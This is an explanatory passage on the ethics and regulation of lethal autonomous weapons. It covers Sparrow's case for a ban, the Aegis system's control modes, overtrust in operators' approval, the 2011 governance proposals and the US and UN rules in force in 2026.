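In his 2016 article, Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or infantry in cities for the foreseeable future, but he concedes that targets are easier to identify elsewhere. There are few civilians underwater, and in air combat it is fairly easy to tell military aircraft from others. Tanks have distinctive shapes and radar and heat signatures, as warships do to a lesser extent. Sparrow writes that existing systems could already distinguish military from civilian machines reliably in such settings, and that autonomous weapons might do so better than people. He therefore rejects the claim that these weapons are "inherently indiscriminate".

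Tests would also be more informative there, because a submarine has much the same acoustic signature in a trial as in a war. But some of the difficulty remains. A warship with a hole below the waterline may need its whole crew to keep it afloat, and so pose no threat, yet look like any other warship on radar.

Despite these concessions, Sparrow supports a ban. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war one must treat an enemy as a person and not just an obstacle. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon chooses its target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die, and that this is disrespectful however accurate the weapon is. He admits that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool of the person who sent it, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, though he thinks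 that is still enough to justify a ban.

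## Taking humans out of the loop

Borenstein expected the US military to hand decisions over to its robots gradually. Anderson and Waxman later described much the same process in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with autonomous weapons arriving "one small automated step at a time", and called increasing automation "frankly inevitable". Navies took several of these steps decades ago.

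### Four settings on one ship

The four settings of the Navy's Aegis system show how control can pass from humans to a machine in stages. Suppose the radar picks up an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship. In "semiautomatic", an officer decides whether to fire at it. In "automatic special", the officer's judgement applies to a kind of threat, not to this particular aircraft. In "automatic", if the system has mistaken an airliner for an attacker, the officer has to notice and step in before it fires. In "casualty", the computer acts alone.

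The first setting keeps a human in the loop and the last takes humans out of it, but the labels are less clear for the settings in between. Marchant and colleagues describe the crew in the "automatic" setting as "kept in the loop", although people who only watch are on the loop at best. A government could likewise promise to keep humans in the loop and mean only that someone would be watching.

Some weapons that can fire at people have a similar switch. Hellström describes the SGR-1, a fixed sentry that Samsung developed for the Korean Demilitarized Zone and that can carry machine guns. Soldiers can operate it by hand or set it to fire by itself. A commander can also turn such a gun off, and *Warfare* raises the question of whether this counts as supervision. It treats the difference between on and out of the loop as mostly one of degree, and adds that a human's ability to monitor and react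 "pales in comparison to the machine". A more useful test might be whether the person has the time and information to stop a particular wrongful attack before the gun fires.

### Speed and broken radio links

Military enthusiasm for robots often has little to do with who makes the decisions. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid." Marchant and colleagues list four motives: robots let fewer soldiers carry out a mission, extend the area over which an army can fight, help each soldier see and strike farther, and keep soldiers away from the most dangerous work. Remote-controlled robots already do much of this. A Predator's crew sits in Nevada, so letting the aircraft choose its own targets would not make them safer.

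The case for removing the human decision therefore rests mainly on speed and communications. According to *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, autonomy would be especially useful in the same two situations: when human reactions are too slow, and when something disrupts the link between operator and drone.

Speed matters most in defence against missiles. If radar first detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, it will arrive in 50 seconds. At three times that speed, defenders have about 17 seconds to identify it, decide whether to fire and shoot it down. Arkin thought the same pressure would spread beyond missile defence. According to Georgia Tech's *Pentagon Exploring Independent Robot Killers* (2009), he said in March 2009 that the rising tempo of battle was pushing autonomy towards "robots making that final, lethal decision".

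This argument is in tension with his claim that robots could be more ethical than soldiers because they can risk waiting before they fire. A robot that waits for a better view gives up the advantage of speed. Both arguments can be sound, but they apply to different missions. Speed matters most against missiles, where there are few civilians to misidentify. A robot searching houses in a village rarely has to decide within 17 seconds, unless the other side also has fast robots.

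Marchant and colleagues write that a robot with a central role in an operation must be able to carry on as a soldier would when it loses contact. It could instead stop firing and return to base, but an enemy could then defeat it with a radio jammer. That is a serious weakness in a war against a well-equipped army, but a much weaker reason for letting the robot decide whom to kill when the enemy is insurgents who have no jammers.

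### Whether cheaper wars become more common

The philosopher Peter Asaro thought that using robots to save soldiers' lives might also make wars easier to start, though saving lives sounds like the least controversial reason to use them. A country's own dead are a large part of a war's burden on its government, and fear of that burden is one reason wars are not more frequent. As Marchant and colleagues summarise the problem, robots could change two judgements a government should make before it fights: whether the war is worth the harm it will do, and whether it has tried everything else first.

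Risking machines instead of soldiers could have a good effect if the cause is just. A government might then defend an ally it would otherwise have abandoned. But the same government might also give up on negotiations sooner and start a war that was unnecessary and therefore unjust. Marchant and colleagues conclude that someone has to inform and monitor the officials who decide on wars, but that there is no need to keep the burdens of war high on purpose.

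Elsewhere in the article, they make the worry more concrete by explaining the appeal of robots. Americans expect their armed forces to be able to fight anywhere in the world but have become less willing to accept casualties, and an ageing population means fewer young recruits. The military therefore needs to accomplish more for each soldier it loses. On this account, robots both save lives in wars that would have happened anyway and let the country keep fighting wars that the public might otherwise refuse to support.

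*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still lists the fear of more wars or killings among the main arguments against autonomous weapons. The argument also applies to remote-controlled drones and cruise missiles, since these spare the attacker's soldiers too. Autonomy adds to the problem mainly because each machine no longer needs an operator, so a country could send far more of them. Even if robots halved the number of civilians killed in each war, more civilians would die overall if wars became more than twice as common. Neither Asaro's supporters nor his critics can reliably estimate how much more common robots would make wars.

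Removing humans may also have military disadvantages. Marchant and colleagues report Singer's suggestion that robots could undermine counterinsurgency campaigns, which depend on local people's trust. Robots cannot get to know residents, who may also take unmanned weapons as a sign that the army sending them is not really committed.

### What Borenstein and his co-authors proposed in 2011

In 2011, Borenstein co-wrote an article on the international governance of autonomous military robots with Arkin and nine others, including a retired brigadier general and a Navy arms control lawyer. A footnote lists his 2008 article among works on law and new military technology. All eleven signed the article jointly, so its views are not necessarily Borenstein's own.

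Marchant and colleagues expected that autonomous robots would "ultimately be deployed" and wanted governments to discuss them before that happened. They drew on a dilemma described by David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology. Early on, nobody knows enough about a new technology's risks to justify restricting it, but by the time the risks are clear, it may be too entrenched to restrict. They believed enough was already known about autonomous robots to start considering rules, and that time was short.

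The article takes no position on Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for crimes committed by an autonomous weapon, but that neutrality is hard to maintain. If Sparrow is right, using these weapons is wrong, and the main task is to stop armies from doing so. The article includes prohibition among the options, but it expects deployment and asks how to manage it, which in practice sets his conclusion aside.

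At the time, no law or treaty dealt specifically with military robots. The United States generally honoured some broad principles, including discrimination, proportionality and commanders' responsibility for foreseeable crimes. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would be lawful, but the United States had not joined it. Marchant and colleagues thought good rules should be clear and realistic, involve everyone with a stake in them, and produce measurable results. They found the existing arrangements "wholly inadequate" by that standard.

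They then turned to treaties and set out the kinds of limits that governments had already accepted on other weapons:

| What the treaty limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | States may not acquire biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful use |
| Development | States may not develop chemical munitions |
| Testing | A 1963 treaty bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water |
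| Deployment | A 2002 treaty told the US and Russia to cut deployed strategic warheads to 1,700–2,200 each |
| Transfer | Nuclear powers may not pass their weapons on to anyone |
| Use | A 1995 protocol bans using lasers designed to blind, but not developing or stockpiling them |

Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in September 2009. The committee was already campaigning for a treaty to limit autonomous armed robots, keep military robots out of space and stop any robot from carrying nuclear weapons. Marchant and colleagues called the wisdom of a treaty "far from clear". Treaties bind only states, which can refuse to join or later withdraw, and terrorist groups might use the robots anyway.

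Verification may be the bigger obstacle. Marchant and colleagues note that the same robot can carry cargo one day and a gun the next, so rules about the technology may not address how it is used. They also warn that limits based on intended use are very hard to check without intrusive inspections. This leaves few good options for a treaty. An inspector can count warheads but cannot tell from looking at an Aegis ship in port which setting the crew will choose in battle.

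One of their legal suggestions seems weak. They thought limits on autonomous robots might be set through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. The most effective argument for using it, they thought, would be that these robots cause unnecessary suffering. But a bullet causes the same wound whoever or whatever chose the target. The treaty also addresses weapons that strike civilians indiscriminately, which fits the objections to these robots much better.

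They expected governments to begin with non-binding measures, which are quicker to agree and easier to revise. For example, scientists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 wrote safety guidelines for genetic engineering, and researchers around the world have largely followed them. This is limited support for voluntary rules, because the US National Institutes of Health soon made its version binding on the scientists it funded. The body that pays for military robot research is usually the one that wants the weapon, so it may have less reason to impose such rules. Groups can also propose competing codes, as three did in synthetic biology.

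Other options included regular meetings between officials, exchanges of technical information and a temporary moratorium on deployment. Governments could also sign a framework convention, which begins with few obligations and adds more later. The agreement to protect the ozone layer started that way and grew much stronger through the Montreal Protocol. Marchant and colleagues did not choose between these measures and thought governments could combine several. George Lucas, one of the eleven, later followed their approach in *Automated Warfare*, where he drew up non-binding principles from points where he thought the debate was converging.

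### When the human only approves

Many of these proposals would be easier to accept if a person still approved every attack, but people in the loop also make terrible mistakes. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, troops under time pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information. One of its examples is the American F-15 pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 after mistaking them for Iraqi ones.

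A machine that recommends targets could help, but people might overtrust it, meaning they rely on it more than its performance justifies. Marchant and colleagues report that Sparrow, in *Building a Better WarBot* (2009), worried about this among soldiers who work alongside robots. The soldiers might assume, for instance, that a robot had finished clearing a road of bombs when it had not, and the mistake could kill them.

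The same habit can make an operator's approval meaningless. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 attacks and 20 of the targets are civilians. An operator who studies every proposal and catches half of the errors prevents ten wrongful attacks. But because the robot is right 98% of the time, checking may start to feel like a waste of effort after a few hundred correct proposals. If the operator comes to approve everything, all 20 wrongful attacks go ahead, just as they would with no human in the loop.

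Saving manpower makes it more likely that humans will be taken out of the loop. If one person supervises ten robots and each asks for permission every five minutes, he has 30 seconds for each request and often has only the robot's sensors to rely on. An army would have to give him more time or a second source of information for his approval to add much.

A human operator's approval may still change who gets the blame. Hellström describes a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds with a delivery robot that made errors. People blamed the robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it first asked a human to confirm. An operator who approves attacks without really checking them could hide a responsibility gap, because there is always someone who approved the attack.

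Borenstein later wrote about overtrust himself. In 2018, he and the roboticists Alan Wagner and Ayanna Howard published *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. His CV also lists a 2018 survey by the three of parents' views on healthcare robots for children.

Borenstein also kept working with Arkin, whose ethical governor was meant to restrain robots. They wrote two articles, in 2016 and 2017, on the ethics of robots that instead nudge people towards better behaviour, such as giving to charity. From 2019 to 2022 they worked on a project, with $500,000 from the National Science Foundation, about competing ethical frameworks and "moral emotions" in the way robots deal with people.

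### The rules in 2026

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, and the revised version was still in force in spring 2026. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they can do by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need. If a weapon changes through machine learning, the military must test it again. The directive also addresses part of the overtrust problem by requiring controls that trained operators can readily understand and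 training in a weapon's limits. Congress has since required yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of these weapons, and notice of any waiver.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty Marchant and colleagues had suggested. In 2023 they gave a group of experts until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a ban that most countries want. *Warfare* lists Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States among the countries that did not support a preemptive ban. Of these, Israel, South Korea and the United States had developed weapons that can fire without a human decision.
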